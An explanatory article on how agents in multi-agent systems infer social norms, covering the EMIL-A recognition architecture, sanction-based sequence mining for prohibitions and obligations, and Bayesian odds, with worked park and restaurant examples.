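# Norm identification in multi-agent systems: how agents infer which norms are in force

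## The problem of finding out which norms are in force

Norm identification is the task of inferring which norms hold in a society when nobody has supplied a list. A norm is a rule that members of a society expect one another to follow. The task is studied in multi-agent systems, where many software agents (programs that pursue goals autonomously) share an environment and interact. Researchers also call it norm learning, norm recognition or norm detection. They have built algorithms for it since about 2007 and tested them mostly in small simulated societies.

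An agent that enters a restaurant in a virtual world such as Second Life may not know whether the staff expect a tip. If it sees a waiter shout at a customer who has eaten, paid and started to leave without tipping, it can recognise the shout as a sign of displeasure, but it does not know the cause. The waiter may be objecting to the missing tip, or to the customer eating before paying, since some restaurants require payment first. It is also possible that this waiter shouts at everybody.

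### Norms, sanctions and habits

Researchers take their categories of norm from deontic logic, the logic of duty. An obligation requires an action or a state of affairs, such as tipping the waiter. A prohibition rules one out, such as dropping litter in a park. A permission usually marks an exception to a general rule. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013) gives the example of students who may run out of a lecture if there is a fire. Most of the algorithms look only for obligations and prohibitions. Obligations are harder to find because an observer who sees a sanction must work out which of the many things that did not happen prompted it.

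A sanction is a punishment for breaking a norm, anything from a fine to a public rebuke. A signalling event is an observable act that the observer (the agent trying to identify the norms) can read as approval or disapproval before it knows the norm behind it. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, note that anyone who sees a policeman writing out an infringement notice knows that there has been a violation, even without knowing which. It is a lot to assume that software can do the same. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* calls sorting events into sanctions and non-sanctions a difficult problem, and its architecture assumes that a separate module has already solved it.

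A norm is something others expect an agent to do, which may differ from what most agents do. Suppose that nine in ten customers at a restaurant leave by the front door and only half leave a tip. Tipping is a norm even though half the customers ignore it, because the waiter minds a great deal when they do. Using the front door is only a regularity, since nobody minds if a customer leaves through the garden. An observer that merely counted how often customers did each thing would wrongly conclude that using the front door is the norm.

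Balke, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation and NorMAS*, report that the research community has no single definition of a norm. They settle on behavioural regularities that guide agents' decisions, and add two more important features, mutual expectation and punishment. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* uses sanctions to distinguish norms from conventions, which are regularities without sanctions. Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini (2007), in *Emergence In the Loop*, had already pointed out that an agent using this criterion would still need to tell a sanction that rests on a norm from plain coercion, such as a gangster shouting at diners until they hand over money. They describe a norm as, intuitively, a *legitimate* prescription, but an observer cannot see legitimacy directly.

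### Why agents cannot always get the norms from someone else

For a long time, agents rarely had to find out which norms were in force, because designers gave them the norms. *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation* (Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual assumption that an institution specifies the norms and all the agents know them in advance. In some systems a designer wrote the norms into the agents' code, while in others the agents consulted a leader, called a "normative advisor", before they acted.

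This approach works in a closed system with one owner and a written rulebook, where agents don't need to infer the norms. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) lists assumptions that such implementations make in various combinations: the norms are static and fixed at design time, newcomers learn the complete set at once, the membership of the society does not change, and every agent is aware of the existing norms. If any of these assumptions fails, an agent needs some way to identify norms, or it risks breaking them unwittingly. All four are doubtful in an open society, a multi-agent system that agents may join or leave at any time.

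In the restaurant example, giving the visitor a list of norms can fail for several reasons. The norm may be unwritten, or it may have changed since someone wrote the list. The restaurant's agents may use different words from the visitor's, so a program that knows only "tip" would not understand a rule about a "service contribution". Computer scientists call this the lack of a shared ontology. Whoever passes on the rules may also misreport them. For example, a waiter benefits if newcomers believe that a 30% tip is customary.

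The natural remedy is to ask other agents, and several of the algorithms include this step. In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, the agent first works out which norms it suspects, then asks a neighbour only about those, partly because a general question could bring back a long list of irrelevant rules, and partly because strangers in an open society may lie. Asking only about suspected norms limits the harm a lie can do, since the agent already has some evidence for each one, but the paper acknowledges that a neighbour can still lie in answer to a yes-or-no question.

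### What goes in and what comes out

An observer inferring norms starts with a stream of observed events D = (e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) and a set H of candidate norms to test. Each event records when it happened, what the action was and which agents took part. For customer A and waiter W, the stream might be: A orders from W, A eats, A pays W, A departs, W shouts at A. The candidates might include "after paying, a customer must tip" and "a customer must not eat before paying". The observer measures the support for each candidate. Depending on the method, the measure may be how often a pattern precedes sanctions, a ratio of cases for and against, or the odds that the norm exists. The observer then keeps either the candidates above some threshold or a fixed number of the best.

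The set H grows quickly. Suppose restaurant customers have six possible actions: arrive, order, eat, pay, tip and depart. Rules of the form "you must do x" and "you must not do x" give 12 candidate norms, and rules of the form "after x you must (or must not) do y" give another 60. But a society may have several norms at once, and these 72 candidates form 2⁷² possible sets, or nearly 5 × 10²¹, before the observer removes the contradictory ones. This is why many methods score one norm at a time.

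More observation does not always show which norm is in force, either. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can get from a to d only through b or through c. A prohibition on going to b after a has the same effect there as an obligation to go to c after a. Similarly, if cash and card are the only ways to pay in the restaurant, "you must pay by card" and "you must not pay cash" produce the same behaviour. An observer cannot tell the two norms apart by watching, and for most purposes does not need to. Balke and colleagues point out that agents that infer norms from their own observations may also arrive at different norms because they observed from different places.

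### Learning, noticing change, and recognising

At least three tasks go under the name of norm identification, and papers often run them together.

An agent that has never encountered tipping has to learn an unknown norm. It must search all of H, and it needs enough evidence to pick one candidate out of dozens.

Noticing that a known norm has changed is hard because the agent has to decide how much old evidence still counts, a question that doesn't arise when learning a norm in a stable society. Suppose an agent has tipped at a restaurant for a month, and the shouting at customers who don't tip has now stopped. The restaurant may have dropped the norm, or every customer may now tip, leaving nobody to shout at. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* acknowledges both explanations, and its agents delete the norm in either case. An agent that deletes a norm wrongly can always learn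 it again, but incurs a sanction in doing so.

An agent that already knows several sets of norms has to recognise which one applies. An experienced traveller, for example, has eaten in the United States, where diners tip, and in New Zealand, where they generally do not, and has stored both sets of rules. It has no new norms to learn and only has to work out which kind of restaurant it is in. With just two hypotheses, a single informative event may be enough. Success at learning norms is weak evidence that a method can recognise which known set applies, because it may relearn the local norms from scratch on every visit. A simulation can also leave out the recognition task by assumption. In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, agents move between societies, but each agent knows when it has crossed a border, as an avatar in Second Life knows when it has left one community's location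 for another.

### A short history

Research on norm identification begins with EMIL, a three-year project funded by the European Commission to study norm innovation, or how new norms arise and spread. Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini, who presented the project in 2007, thought this process had to run in two directions. Patterns emerge from interactions between individual agents, then "immerge" into the agents' minds and change their behaviour. An agent could hardly take in a norm it had not recognised, so the design included norm recognition.

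In 2009, *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, by Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues at the University of Otago, described an agent that works out the norms of a public park by observation, using punishments as evidence. The group extended the approach to obligations in 2010, testing it on tipping in a restaurant, and treated prohibitions more fully in 2013. These methods mine the events that precede sanctions, so they only work where sanctions occur. Oren and Meneguzzi, in a 2013 workshop paper that they posted online in 2020, instead used the behaviour of law-abiding agents. Their observer compares the plans these agents carry out with the plans they could have carried out to identify what they are avoiding.

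One approach thus depended on agents breaking norms and the other, in its basic form, on agents keeping them. Researchers from both groups then worked together on *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, a 2015 extended abstract by Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, which outlined a probabilistic method that learns from both compliance and violation. The full paper followed in 2016. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) took a cognitive science approach and noted that there was still little research on how social norms are inferred. In *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020) used a dataset of world news events instead of simulations. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) removed the need to list every candidate norm in advance.

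In their 2013 chapter, Andrighetto and colleagues noted that agents in the two data-mining studies had few actions to choose from, only four in one study and eight in the other. They also reported that researchers at a 2011 workshop had complained about the lack of agreed benchmark problems. Each group tested its own algorithm in a small world it had built itself, so success rates from different papers can seldom be compared.

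### Odds, precision and recall

The probabilistic methods rest on Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should shift belief in a hypothesis. For a hypothesis H and data D:

p(H | D) = p(H) × p(D | H) / p(D)

The term p(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the new data, and p(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing such data if H were true. The nuisance is p(D), the probability of the data under any hypothesis whatever. To compute it the observer would need a complete list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true, and norms do not oblige, since several can hold together. Cranefield and colleagues therefore work with odds. They compare each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there is no norm, H₀, and p(D) cancels:

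odds of H against H₀ after D = odds before D × p(D | H) / p(D | H₀)

In an invented example, an observer starts with odds of 0.5 that a tipping norm is in force, so it considers "no norm" twice as likely. Suppose that waiters shout at 60% of customers who leave without tipping if the norm exists, and at 5% of customers, out of bad temper, if it doesn't. The observer sees a waiter shout at a non-tipper. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, so the odds rise from 0.5 to 6. Then another non-tipper leaves without being shouted at. The likelihood ratio is now 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, so the odds fall to about 2.5.

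The odds of 6 compare the tipping norm only with there being no norm at all. The first customer had also eaten before paying, so a rival norm, "pay before you eat", explains the shout equally well. With the same starting odds and the same rate of shouting, its odds also rise to 6. To separate the two, the observer needs to see a customer who eats first, pays, tips and leaves without being shouted at. Going by the waiter's reaction alone, this customer leaves the odds of the tipping norm at 6 and cuts those of the rival to 2.5. The same formula works for the experienced traveller. If H is "American rules apply here" and H₀ is "New Zealand rules apply here", with the same rates of shouting, one shout at a non-tipper multiplies the odds by 12.

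Researchers mostly grade the results by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the norms named by the observer that are actually in force, while recall is the share of the norms in force that the observer names. If a restaurant has four norms and the observer names five, three of them correctly, its precision is 60% (3/5) and its recall is 75% (3/4). Either figure alone is easy to inflate. For example, an observer that declared all 72 candidates to be norms would have 100% recall but under 6% precision.

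Cranefield and colleagues evaluate inferred norms by the behaviour they permit rather than by comparing the norms themselves, because differently worded norms can overlap or be equivalent. Precision is the share of the plans an agent chooses under its inferred norms that comply with the real norms. Recall is the share of all compliant plans that the agent's inferred norms permit. Suppose there are ten ways to spend an evening in the restaurant, and six of them break no norm. If the agent's inferred norms permit five, of which four are compliant, precision is 4/5 and recall is 4/6.

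An observer that infers too many norms loses precision when a study counts norms. When a study counts behaviour, the same observer loses recall instead, because it rules out actions nobody would have objected to. Its precision may look excellent.

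## Recognising a norm from what others say and do

People talk about norms as well as acting on them, and a newcomer can use both as evidence. EMIL-A, an agent architecture produced by the EMIL project, does this. An agent that hears "you must tip" suspects a norm, then watches what others do before believing in it. *On the Immergence of Norms* (Andrighetto, Campenni and colleagues, 2007) describes an early version, a module for recognising existing norms and conforming to them. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) explains the recognition step in detail and reports a simulation that uses it.

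EMIL-A agents act on their beliefs, desires and intentions. Two older designs of the same kind, BOID and BDOING, added obligations to these but had no module for finding out what the obligations were.

The recognition module, the only one that matters for norm identification, produces normative beliefs, which are beliefs that a certain behaviour is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for certain agents in a certain scenario. The norm adoption module then determines whether the belief gives the agent a goal. The agent adopts the norm only if it expects this to help it achieve a goal it already has. The compliance module acts on the new goal unless the agent has already achieved it or has more important goals that conflict with it. An EMIL-A agent can therefore believe that diners must tip and still leave without tipping.

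### What the observer receives

Each thing the observer sees or hears reaches the module as a vector of four elements, (X, α, T, Y). X is the source, meaning the agent that acted or spoke. α is the action, which is also the potential norm. T is the type of input, and Y is the observer. There are five types, which the norm "answer when asked" can illustrate:

| Type of input | What it is | Example |
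|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (B) | An action or reaction that the observer sees | Paul answers a question |
| Assertion (A) | A plain description of the world | "When asked, Paul answers" |
| Request (R) | A request for action | "Could you answer when asked?" |
| Deontic (D) | A statement with "must", "must not" or "may" | "You must answer when asked" |
| Normative valuation (V) | A judgement that something is right, wrong, proper or improper | "It is impolite not to answer when asked" |

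If Maria tells a newcomer N that people must answer when asked, N receives (Maria, answer when asked, D, N).

The vector has no element for the place or the group, although a normative belief is supposed to cover a given scenario and a given set of agents. The action can include part of the scenario ("when asked"), but N cannot tell from the vector whether Maria's rule binds everyone or only members of her team.

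### One norm on its way through the memory

The module has a long-term memory, the normative board, which holds the agent's normative beliefs in order of salience. Salience is how active a norm is within a group and in a given context. The module also has a two-layer working memory, where the agent processes new inputs.

When an input arrives, the module checks whether the board already holds the norm. If it does, the agent only updates the norm's salience. If it doesn't, the next step depends on the type of input. A deontic or a valuation goes straight to the second layer and creates a candidate normative belief, such as "one must answer when asked". The candidate makes the agent look for matching behaviours, assertions and requests and store them in the first layer. Once conforming behaviour passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief and moves to the board. If no further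 instances of the action appear, the candidate leaves the working memory after a fixed time.

Suppose N joins the mailing list of an open-source software project, the kind of community Andrighetto and colleagues chose for applying EMIL. All the numbers here are invented. N's threshold is 70% compliance over at least ten questions, and a candidate norm expires after 30 days without new evidence.

- Days 1 to 4: N sees five people answer questions. It has no candidate for these answers to support, so they have no effect.
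- Day 5: Maria writes "You must answer when asked". N creates the candidate.
- Day 20: N has now seen four more questions, two of which got an answer. Compliance stands at 50%.
- Day 40: N has seen ten questions since Maria's message, and eight got an answer. Compliance is 80%, and the norm enters the board.

If only four of the ten questions had been answered, the candidate would have stayed below the threshold. It wouldn't have expired, since each answer is a fresh instance of the action, so N could keep it indefinitely. If nobody had asked anything for 30 days, the candidate would have expired although nobody had broken the norm. This is a problem for norms that seldom apply. An agent that hears "you must leave the building when the alarm sounds" will probably have dropped the candidate long before the alarm first sounds.

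The minimum of ten questions is an addition to the published design. Cecconi and colleagues describe the threshold as the percentage of the population that complies, but also say that an agent can reach it by observing a given number of agents perform the action. N would accept the norm after a single answered question if only the percentage mattered, and on a list where 92 out of 100 questions went unanswered if only a count of eight mattered. It is also unclear whether assertions count, because the agent stores them but the threshold is defined only in terms of behaviour. If they did count, one member could push a norm over the threshold by reporting that Paul, Ana and everybody else answer questions.

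"Answer when asked" is an obligation, and obligations suit this design because the observer can see compliance. People comply with "you must not swear" by not swearing, which produces no event to count. N could count everyone who had an opportunity to swear and didn't, but it would have to decide what an opportunity is. Permissions suit the design even less, because someone who may answer conforms whether they answer or keep quiet.

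### Why a statement and an example are both needed

Cecconi and colleagues insist that neither source is enough alone. Others' conduct must confirm a prescription, because it shows whether the norm is active. This protects N against rules that someone states but nobody follows. Maria may be new herself, she may be quoting a rule that the list abandoned years ago, or she may simply want people to answer her questions.

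Because it requires a prescription, an EMIL-A agent doesn't treat a mere habit as a norm. In the restaurant example, an agent that never hears anyone say "you must use the front door" won't come to believe that this is a norm, however many customers it sees leave that way. The EMIL researchers require a prescription because they reject the view, common in game theory, that a norm is just a regularity that has emerged from agents' individual interests. Andrighetto and colleagues argue that this view explains how conventions multiply but has trouble explaining how anyone could set out to change one. They wanted a theory that treated norms as something between convention and coercion, and distinct from both.

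The combined test can still mistake a habit for a norm fairly easily. If one customer who is preoccupied with the garden tells N that people must leave by the front door, and N then sees nine in ten customers do so, N puts the habit on the board as a norm. *Normal = Normative?* (Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues, 2009) defines norms as behaviours that spread *because* the corresponding commands and beliefs spread. The module checks only that a command and a matching behaviour both occurred, not whether one led to the other.

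An agent can mistake coercion for a norm in the same way. If a gangster announces that diners must hand over their money and they all do, the agent has observed both a deontic and behaviour that conforms to it. The vector records who spoke, so an agent could in principle discount what gangsters say, but the published process does not use the source.

The test also rejects some real norms. With a threshold of 70%, N would never recognise the tipping norm, since only half the customers tip. Lowering the threshold to 40% would make N recognise tipping, but also anything else that somebody recommends and a large minority happens to do.

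Missing the norms that nobody mentions is a more serious problem, because the best-established norms may be the ones people least need to state. EMIL-I-A is a later extension of the architecture (the extra I stands for "internalizer"). Its designers put 50 agents in a simulated market for web services and varied how many knew the norms at the start. When none did, no agent ever stated a norm or recognised one. When 10% did, the others came to recognise the norms too, so the society needed some agents who would state norms, but only a few.

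### Raising and lowering salience

An agent either recognises a norm or does not, but the salience of a recognised norm varies. In EMIL-I-A, a newly recognised norm starts with a salience of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step the agent combines six kinds of evidence, using fixed weights, and adjusts the salience up or down. Two of the six are forms of punishment. One only makes the offender worse off. The other also includes a message that a norm has been broken, and the designers use the word "sanction" only for this kind.

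| Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent itself complies (or violates) | +0.99 (or −0.99) |
| Neighbours comply | +0.33 |
| Neighbours violate the norm and go unpunished | −0.66 |
| Bare penalties | +0.33 |
| Penalties with a message | +0.99 |
| Someone explicitly invokes the norm | +0.99 |

Each item except the agent's own conduct is expressed as a proportion, such as the share of neighbours who comply. The designers took the values and their order from Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren's 1990 research on littering, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*.

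Under these weights, unpunished violations lower a norm's salience. If the agent leaves its own conduct aside, and nobody punishes anyone or mentions the norm, salience holds steady when two-thirds of the neighbours comply (0.67 × 0.33 against 0.33 × 0.66) and falls when fewer do. If half the customers in the restaurant tip and the waiter rebukes each of the others for breaking the norm, compliance contributes about 0.17, the rebukes 0.99, and unpunished violations nothing, so salience rises. The salience rule can therefore handle a norm that people often break but others defend, which a 70% threshold would reject. Unfortunately, the agent applies the rule only to norms it has already recognised.

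The weight on the agent's own conduct is harder to defend. Suppose that N always answers questions on a list where everyone else ignores them and nobody objects. The weighted evidence sums to 0.99 − 0.66 = +0.33, so the norm becomes more salient to N although no one else follows it. If instead N never answers while everyone else always does, the sum is −0.99 + 0.33 = −0.66, and the norm becomes less salient. Unless somebody punishes or invokes the norm, N's own behaviour always determines whether its salience rises or falls. An agent that uses this sum to measure what a group expects can therefore mistake its own habits for evidence about other people, though the sum may be a fair model of how committed a person feels to a rule.

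### The Three Coloured World

Cecconi and colleagues studied what difference it makes to a society when some members can recognise norms. In their simulation, the Three Coloured World, agents move around a grid and colour the cell they are on red, black or grey. Some agents cannot recognise norms, others can but have no active norm yet, and a third group has norms that influence its choices.

Every agent has two goals, each of which it follows with some probability. One is to imitate its neighbours' colour. The other is to minimise "interference" with the cells already coloured within its view, which depends on the colour it picks:

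- red: 2 × (black cells) + 0.75 × (grey cells)
- black: 2 × (red cells) + 0.75 × (grey cells)
- grey: 0.75 × (red cells + black cells)

Grey is the compromise colour. If an agent sees four red cells, three black and two grey, the interference scores are 7.5 for red, 9.5 for black and 5.25 for grey, so grey interferes least. But if all nine cells are red, red scores 0 and grey 6.75. Once a colour dominates an area, keeping it serves both goals.

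Agents that recognise norms also aim to use the colour that their most salient norm prescribes. They send one another messages such as "You must use grey when colouring the world", which can create candidate beliefs as described above. The simulation used a simplified EMIL-A in which the recognition module alone drove the agents' decisions about norms. Cecconi and colleagues varied the share of normative agents and averaged the results over 30 runs per condition.

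Without normative agents, every run ended with the whole world in one colour, which could be red, black or grey. With normative agents, there was more grey at the end, and some worlds settled into a stable mixture. The number of runs that ended in two colours grew linearly with the share of normative agents, and grey was always one of the two. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that imitation is enough to produce regularity but does not ensure a socially desirable one, whereas normative agents preserve some diversity and favour the less disruptive colour. They add that grey is only "better" if there is a reason outside the model to prefer it, such as grey standing for behaviour that avoids conflict.

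This is weak evidence about norm identification. Different agents may prescribe different colours, so the world has no correct norm for them to find, and precision and recall cannot be calculated. The experiment measures how recognition affects a society, assuming that recognition works. Even that effect might not depend on recognition. Agents that obeyed any instruction they heard, without waiting for others to comply, might also have broken up the single-colour worlds, and the experiment has no such agents for comparison. The 2009 simulations by Andrighetto and colleagues, which have several settings with a barrier between them, come closer to measuring what agents believe, because their agents can form normative beliefs that differ from the most frequent action.

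### Must the observer already understand norms?

Cranefield and colleagues object that the EMIL observer already knows how to interpret normative statements, and so starts with an implicit notion of a norm. A real newcomer, they say, may not know what the norms might be or why somebody is being punished. They also summarise the EMIL method as treating the more prevalent of two behaviours as the norm. Going by Cecconi and colleagues' description of the process, this summary leaves out the prescription and makes the method look more like simple counting than it is.

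The objection confuses two kinds of knowledge. An EMIL-A agent has to know what "must" means, but it needn't know in advance that there is a norm about answering questions, because it can learn the norm's content from Maria's sentence. Similarly, people who move abroad often speak the language but don't know the customs. The core vocabulary is also small. Three modal verbs cover all the deontics, and they mean the same thing on a mailing list as in a restaurant.

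Valuations are much harder to recognise. "It is impolite not to answer" is clear enough, but people also say "we tend to reply here" or "nice of you to get back to us", and the second may be a rebuke. EMIL-A avoids this difficulty because every input reaches the module already labelled with its type. The observer must also match words to deeds, and decide, for instance, whether a reply after three weeks counts as answering. EMIL-I-A explicitly assumes that both problems are solved. Its agents know which actions comply with which norms, and they never misunderstand the messages that accompany penalties. Cranefield and colleagues are right on this point, and the simulations offer no evidence that an agent could do the interpreting itself.

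Their own method makes a similar but smaller assumption, that its observer can recognise a sign of displeasure. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, likewise assume that agents recognise such signals from previous experience. They list three differences between their approach and EMIL's: theirs starts from reactions such as shouting, uses a data-mining algorithm to infer the norm, and keeps candidate norms separate from identified ones. But EMIL-A, as Cecconi and colleagues describe it, makes a similar separation, with candidates in the working memory and accepted norms on the board. The two approaches differ mostly in the kind of signal the observer must already understand.

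EMIL-A requires agents to understand more, but lets them infer more as a result. A customer who hears "you must tip" can go straight to one of the 72 candidates in the restaurant example, while one who hears a wordless shout still has to work out what provoked it. EMIL-A can take the shout as input, since "behaviour" includes reactions, but only a deontic or a valuation can create a candidate. A designer could let the agent treat the shout as a valuation, roughly "that was wrong", but EMIL-A gives the agent no way to find out what "that" was. Mining the events that come before sanctions is one way to try to find out.

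## Mining sanctions for prohibitions and obligations

An observer that cannot understand what others say about norms can still infer them by looking at what happened before a sanction, such as a shout. The Otago group built an observer that does this. It records what the agents around it do, extracts the few events before each sanction, and counts which actions recur among them. The counting method comes from association rule mining, a branch of data mining that finds items that tend to occur together, such as nappies and beer in the same shopping basket.

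### What the observer stores

The observer records every event it sees in a belief base, in entries such as "time 2: A litters" or "time 5: B sanctions A". A filter copies signalling events, such as yelling or head-shaking, into a separate store and labels them all "sanction". The design also allows for rewards, but the algorithms use only punishments.

The agent also stores personal norms and group norms separately. Its personal norms are its own views about how agents should behave, which others may not share. Its group norms are those it has inferred from what it has seen and experienced. In the researchers' simulated park, the process starts when agents with a personal norm against littering punish litterers. Agents that see the punishment may then infer a group norm. In the main experiment, 46 of the 100 agents littered and only four punished anyone, so the "group norm" the others had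 to discover began as the personal norm of 4% of the population. It fits the definition of a norm only if the other agents come to expect one another not to litter.

Four parameters control the search. The values are those of the park experiment in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*.

| Parameter | What it sets | Value in the park |
|---|---|---|
| History length | How far back the observer remembers | 20 time steps |
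| Window size | How many events before a sanction it examines | 3 |
| Norm identification threshold | The share of sanctions that a sequence must precede to become a candidate norm | 25%, 50% or 100% |
| Norm inference frequency | How long it waits between searches | 5 iterations |

### Searching for a prohibition

Savarimuthu and colleagues introduced the algorithm in 2010 as Candidate Norm Inference. The 2013 paper presents a revised version, Prohibition Norm Identification. Both papers use the same worked example, in which park visitors can eat (e), litter (l) and move (m).

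Suppose A eats (e), litters (l) and moves (m), and then B sanctions A. With a window of three events, the observer records the episode elm. In the example, it collects ten episodes: three of ele, two each of elm, lel and mel, and one of eel. The threshold is 50%.

The algorithm first counts single actions. Eating (e) and littering (l) each occur in all ten episodes and moving in only four, so it drops moving. It then builds every ordered pair from the remaining actions. The pair el occurs in 100% of the episodes, le in 50%, ee in 10% and ll in none, which leaves el and le. From these it builds ele (30%) and lel (20%), which both fall below the threshold. The candidates are therefore prohibitions on eating, on littering, on eating and then littering, and on littering and then eating. Raising the threshold to 100% removes only the last.

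Dropping m at the start saves a lot of computation. A sequence can't occur in more episodes than its parts do, so no sequence containing m could have passed. The algorithm checks nine of the 39 sequences it could form from three actions and a window of three. With eight actions and a window of five, it could form 37,448.

The Otago group could not use the standard mining algorithms unchanged. Apriori, the best known, ignores order and so treats el and le as the same. WINEPI, designed for event sequences, respects order but never repeats an event within a sequence. Norms sometimes depend on repetition. A park's norms might allow one dropped wrapper but not two, and an auction house might forbid anyone who has just won three items of a type from bidding for a fourth. The group therefore changed the step that builds longer sequences so that it also generates ee and ll.

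This change does less than it seems to. In the worked example, ll scores 0% even though both lel episodes (litter, eat, litter) contain two acts of littering, so the algorithm evidently counts only consecutive events. It would therefore detect a norm against littering twice only if offenders littered twice with no other event in between.

In an earlier version from 2009, Savarimuthu and colleagues arranged the events before sanctions in a tree of conditional probabilities, where a single action scored only if it came immediately before the sanction. On the same ten episodes, eating scored 30% and littering 50%, so with a cut-off of 50%, eating alone did not become a candidate. The later versions count an action anywhere in the window, so eating scores 100%. The older rule was better at excluding actions that were not being punished, but it would miss the real offence whenever the litterer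 took a step before the punisher reacted.

To rule out more innocent actions, the 2010 algorithm removed some common events before it searched. It dropped any event that made up more than a set share of everything the observer had seen, because something as common as moving was unlikely to be the offence. This is reasonable for walking in a park, but it could also hide a norm that agents break constantly. The 2013 version leaves out this step.

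### Littering in the park

The park experiments had 50 agents that never littered, 46 that did, and another four that didn't litter and punished littering with some probability. Eating was allowed. The 2010 and 2013 reports of the experiment list these candidate norms for one observer:

| Threshold | Candidates, 2010 | Candidates, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | e, el, l, ee, le, lel, eee | e, el, l, le, lel, ee, eel |
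| 50% | e, el, l | e, el, l, le, lel |
| 100% | e | e, el, l |

The bottom row for 2010 shows a failure at the strictest threshold. The only candidate was a prohibition on eating, which nobody punished. Littering, the actual offence, was missed because it appeared in only half of the recorded episodes. Most likely, litterers often did three other things before the punisher reached them, which pushed the littering out of the window.

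The 2013 run did better because littering remained a candidate at every threshold. But eating also scored 100%, so no threshold could separate the two. If only "l" counts as correct, precision is one in three at the strictest setting and one in seven at the loosest. The Otago researchers did not calculate precision, and in 2010 they acknowledged that they had not tested for false positives or false negatives, such as those caused by a rogue agent punishing random actions. They left the filtering to a later step, in which the observer asks another agent about each candidate.

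Eating appears to be prohibited because the algorithm measures the share of sanctions that an action precedes, when it would be more useful to measure how often a sanction follows the action. In an invented example, 100 visitors each eat once, 46 of them then litter, and the punishers catch half of the litterers. Eating and littering both precede all 23 sanctions, so both score 100%. But a sanction follows littering 50% of the time and eating only 23% of the time. None of the 54 visitors who ate without littering was sanctioned, which shows that eating is not what the punishers sanction. The observer's belief base includes those 54 cases, but the algorithm discards everything except the events before sanctions.

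The group also let agents adjust the parameters during a run. An agent started with a threshold of 50%, raised it by five points while its norms stayed the same, and lowered it by five when it found none. In a park with one stable norm, the threshold climbed to 100%. This was meant to save computation, since a higher threshold leaves fewer sequences to build. In the 2010 run, though, an agent that went from 50% to 55% would have dropped littering as a candidate norm and kept eating, because support measures only how common an action is before sanctions.

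Agents adjusted their inference frequency in a similar way. An agent that had found all the norms waited five iterations longer before each new search, and returned to the original interval when a new norm appeared. To test the method in more complicated worlds, the group raised the number of distinct events to 8, 16 and 24. They report that the results were consistent but required more computation.

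One experiment measured whether identifying norms benefited agents. Agents could move between two parks, only one of which had punishers. A litterer gained one point for littering and lost one when punished, and each piece of litter also took a small fraction of a point from every agent in the park. Non-litterers lost a point when they saw littering and gained one when they didn't. Agents moved to whichever park suited them, and in time the litterers gathered in the park without punishers and the others in the park with them. When agents could also infer norms, this sorting finished 100 iterations sooner, because a litterer could leave once it understood the rule instead of waiting until repeated punishment had lowered its score. This benefit depends on inferring the right rule, and the experiment did not measure the effect of inferring a wrong one.

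### When the offence is something that did not happen

Mining can only find patterns that are in the data. A customer who leaves a restaurant without tipping produces the same entries as any other customer, except for the tip. An observer running the prohibition algorithm there would find that paying and leaving precede every sanction, and would suspect that paying or leaving is prohibited.

The Otago group's solution, Obligation Norm Inference, compares visits that ended in a sanction with those that did not. The observer first groups events by pairs of agents, so customer A's visit to waiter W becomes the sequence order, eat, pay, depart, sanction. It then follows four steps, using two thresholds instead of one.

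1. It separates the episodes that contain a sanction from those that don't.
2. It mines the sanctioned episodes for sequences that reach the first threshold. In the group's example, with the threshold at 100%, these are "pay", "depart" and "pay, depart".
3. For each of these, it picks out the unsanctioned episodes that contain the same events in the same order. Two of the six unsanctioned episodes in the example contain "pay, depart".
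4. It mines these episodes for longer sequences that include the original one and reach the second threshold. At 100%, the results are "pay, tip, depart" and "eat, pay, tip, depart".

Customers who paid and departed were shouted at unless they tipped in between. The observer's candidate norm is therefore "after paying, a customer must tip". The longer sequence gives a slightly narrower version, "after eating and paying, a customer must tip".

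The third step has to allow gaps between events. Otherwise, "pay, tip, depart" would not count as containing "pay, depart", and the algorithm could never find the tip. Obligation mining therefore needs looser sequence matching than the park example uses.

The comparison also produces some false candidates. In the second step, "pay" qualifies by itself. If every customer eats before paying, then "eat, pay" occurs in all the unsanctioned episodes that include a payment, and it passes the fourth step as a possible obligation to eat first. But the customers who were shouted at had eaten too, so they can't have been sanctioned for failing to eat. None of the four steps removes a sequence for being just as common among sanctioned customers.

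A more serious difficulty is that waiters do not punish everyone. A non-tipper who gets away with it goes into the unsanctioned pile and looks like a customer in good standing. The restaurant simulation had 25 tipping customers and 21 who never tipped. Suppose the waiters punish a share q of the non-tippers, all customers visit equally often, and the observer sees a fair sample. Among the unsanctioned customers who paid and left, the share who tipped is

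25 / (25 + 21 × (1 − q)).

If waiters punish half of the non-tippers, this comes to 70%. With the second threshold at 80%, which the group used in one experiment, the observer would reject the tipping norm until waiters punished slightly more than 70% of offenders. At a threshold of 100%, a single unpunished non-tipper in the observer's memory is enough to make it miss the norm. More evidence can therefore make this method worse, because an observer with a longer memory is more likely to remember an unpunished non-tipper.

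Prohibition mining doesn't have this weakness. If punishers ignore most litterers, there are fewer sanctions to study, but littering still comes before each of them. Lax enforcement doesn't mislead the algorithm because it never examines unsanctioned episodes, which is also why it cannot rule out eating as a prohibited action.

### Tipping in the restaurant

The restaurant simulation had 50 agents, 46 customers and four waiters, on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The waiters punished non-tippers with some probability. All the agents tried to infer norms, and each could see others only within a set distance. They found the tipping norm faster when they could see further and when they remembered more.

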